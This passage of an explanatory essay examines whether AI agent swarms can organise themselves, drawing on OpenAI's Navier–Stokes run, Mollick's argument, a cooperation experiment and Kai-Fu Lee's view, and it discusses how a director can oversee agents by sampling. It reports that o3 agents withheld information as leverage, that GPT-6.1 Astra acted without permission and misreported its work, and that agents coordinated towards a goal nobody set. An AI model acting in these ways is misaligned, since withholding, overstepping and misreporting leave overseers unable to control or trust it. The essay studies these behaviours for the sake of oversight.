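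The proof covers the versions of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. These are part of the official problem, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people mean the versions without a force when they talk about the Navier–Stokes problem. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a separate proof for a fluid without a force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside their team had yet confirmed it.

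OpenAI says it will not claim the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* (2018) require publication in an approved outlet and a wait of at least two years. Mathematicians must also broadly accept the proof, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

The Cambridge mathematician Anders Hansen and his colleagues have since found that the Lean code and the written proof do not match. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), they compare an estimate in the written proof with its counterpart in the code, and find that the code proves a weaker statement. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof, which mathematicians have been trying to follow, is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution,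 and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

### Mollick's change of mind

Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, had spent a year writing that people would have to manage agents, deciding what to delegate and how to organise the group. He expected this to take careful construction, much like building a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (autumn 2026), in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he says he was wrong. He now thinks models can learn to organise work too, and he calls his mistake an instance of the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's name for a pattern in which better learning and more computing power outperform elaborate human designs.

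Mollick's main evidence is the Navier–Stokes run, in which he finds the coordination structure "remarkably thin". People did give few directions, and nobody could have assigned tasks to 10,000 agents by hand. But OpenAI's staff acted as a head office would, deciding which problems deserved the agents, dividing the agents into groups and carrying ideas from one group to another. Mollick's argument is strongest inside each group, where agents exchanged ideas without a person involved. OpenAI does not explain how those agents divided the work, so they may have had their own layers of management.

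In a smaller case, Mollick asked Codex for ideas for his next post, and it started three agents. When he sketched three teams in a few sentences (brainstormers, researchers and a panel of readers), it started thirteen. He takes this to show how little organising he had to do, but his few sentences still changed the result a great deal.

He explains the change by arguing that much of management exists because organisations consist of people. People have their own goals, which creates what economists call the principal-agent problem. Information is scattered among them, and they may forget it or prefer not to share it. Communication among them takes a lot of time and effort, so a manager can oversee only so many people and Brooks's law applies. He says agents have far fewer of these problems.

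### Do agents lack these failings?

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (April 2026) tests all three premises with a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other and are all told to maximise the group's revenue. Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds, starting with 100 pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, each of which needs four particular pieces, and a public list shows who holds what. An agent can request and send any number of pieces, and keeps a copy of whatever it sends. A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits each task as soon as it is finished completes 204 tasks.

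The experimenters also automated each half of the exchange separately. In one version, software made all the requests, and the agents only answered them and submitted their tasks. In the other, software answered every request, and the agents only made requests and submitted their tasks. The table gives the number of tasks completed as a percentage of the number the simple program completed with the same number of agents.

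| Model | 10 agents | 20 agents | 10 agents, software asks | 10 agents, software answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 73.1% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 50.9% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 46.7% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.4% | 20.4% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.9% | 30.3% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 27.1% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
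| o3 | 16.9% | 18.3% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 6.7% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Mollick's first premise, that agents don't protect their turf, fails for OpenAI's o3. Its agents did nearly perfectly when software answered the requests and very badly when the agents had to answer them. In 39 per cent of the notes they wrote before acting, they mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one they called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The premise holds for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote no such notes and answered nearly all requests.

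The evidence of withholding is weaker for the other models. The experimenters also blame o3-mini's failures on withholding, but in the ordinary game its agents answered 95 per cent of requests, and almost none of their notes mentioned leverage. The agents did much worse when software asked every holder for every missing piece in every round. The number of requests might explain that just as well as a reluctance to share.

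The second premise concerns scattered information. Each agent held only part of the information, as people do, but could look up who held what. Agents can share what they know much faster than people, but GPT-5-mini's agents still answered only 45 per cent of the requests they received. In a larger experiment described earlier, teams of up to 100 agents stopped exchanging messages long before every agent had heard from all the others.

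The comparison of 10 agents with 20 is the best evidence on the third premise, low communication overhead. Messages were free, but six of the eight models achieved a smaller share of the possible output with 20 agents than with 10. Results varied a lot between runs, and the fall is clear only for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the two best cooperators. The larger groups usually still did more work in total. Sonnet 4's output rose by about half and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 82 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1's did not rise at all. This is the part of Brooks's curve where each extra worker helps less than the one before but does not yet slow the project.

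*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports a much steeper loss, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency falling from 99.8 per cent with ten agents to 73.2 per cent with 20. The comparison is unreliable because the ten-agent figure is the share of ready tasks that the agents submitted, while the 20-agent figures match a different measure, the number of completed tasks divided by 400.

AI agents can also have a limited span of control. Cursor's single lead agent failed when it had to plan, supervise, review and merge at once, and Cursor's quality checker held up hundreds of workers. Mollick could reply that all these models are now old, and that the model in the Navier–Stokes run was far stronger. Nobody has repeated the game with models of that strength. General ability did not predict cooperation among the eight models, but eight are too few to show that it never will.

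Explicit rules and small rewards for sharing both worked in the game, and the rewards alone nearly tripled o3's output. Managers design such rules and incentives for people, so these remedies fit Mollick's old position better than his new one, though a stronger model might not need them.

Mollick says he does not know how well agents that organise themselves will handle the long, dull work that fills most of an organisation's time. He also expects the principal-agent problem to shift to the relationship between the agents and the people they work for. His example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved because, in testing, it acted without permission and misreported what it had done.

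### People in the middle

Kai-Fu Lee, who heads 01.AI and used to run Google's business in China, wrote a Financial Times column called *AI agents need middle managers too*. Despite the title, he argues for human middle managers who direct agents and answer for the results, not for agents as managers.

He agrees with Mollick about one part of the job. Middle managers exist partly because no executive can read every document or talk to every employee, and information can be lost or distorted at each level of communication. AI can now read the meeting transcripts, support tickets and shared documents directly. A system with access to all the records at Lee's company found that two teams had spent three months building the same feature without anyone noticing. A director could similarly use an agent to review the work done under an orchestrator, and Cursor's engineers did search their agents'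 logs with AI. The agent's summary can also lose detail, but the director can ask for the original.

Lee expects a shorter chain of command, with an executive team above people who each own one outcome, such as a product or a market, from beginning to end. According to UDN's *李開復預言新時代* (November 2026), he thinks there may be far fewer middle managers who only relay messages. His company gives people who lead teams of AI well up to three times the usual shares, and they can lose this reward if they do badly.

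Lee adds a reason for management that is missing from Mollick's list. Somebody has to bear the consequences of a decision, and an agent has no shares or job to lose. Better agents would not remove this reason, because it doesn't depend on human weakness. One director could in principle answer for everything in a company. But a person can hardly answer for work they know nothing about, and one person can know only so much, so a company may need several such people. Lee supports his view with his own experience and the history of Google, which removed its managers in the early 2000s and brought them back within months, when Larry Page was overwhelmed by staff disputes and by expense reports, which agents could probably handle.

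### A span of one

When a director manages agents through a root planner, Graicunas's count falls to one, and fan-out also makes the load look manageable. If a planner runs for a week and takes an hour of the director's attention, the fan-out formula gives a limit of 168 / 1 + 1, or 169 planners, each with hundreds of agents below it. Nobody would say that a person controls 169 such planners. Both measures count the demands on the director's attention. In an ordinary company, those demands are a fair guide to control, because a manager who attends to few people usually knows what they are doing. They are a poor guide when a layer of agents reduces them by hiding most of the work.

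Good coordination among the agents does not restore control. In July 2026, a large group of agents under test coordinated towards a goal that nobody had set, which a badly organised group would have been less able to do.

Two other quantities seem more useful than the number of direct reports. One is how many decisions the agents make that the director would have wanted to make. At Cursor, these included the browser's architecture and libraries, and the director learned of them from the finished code. The other is how long an unwanted action can continue before somebody sees it. Neither has to grow with the number of agents, but both tend to grow with neglect time, which people usually treat as a benefit.

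A director who cannot read everything can still read a random sample. If 1 per cent of commits contain a certain kind of fault, a director who reads 20 commits chosen at random has an 18 per cent chance of finding an example, and one who reads 300 has a 95 per cent chance. These chances are almost the same whether the agents made 10,000 commits or a million, so sampling, unlike a chain of supervisors, needs no extra layers as the group grows. It works only if the director can recognise the fault, and reading 300 commits takes several days. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss a single harmful action among a million, so the director has to prevent such actions beforehand by limiting what the agents can reach.
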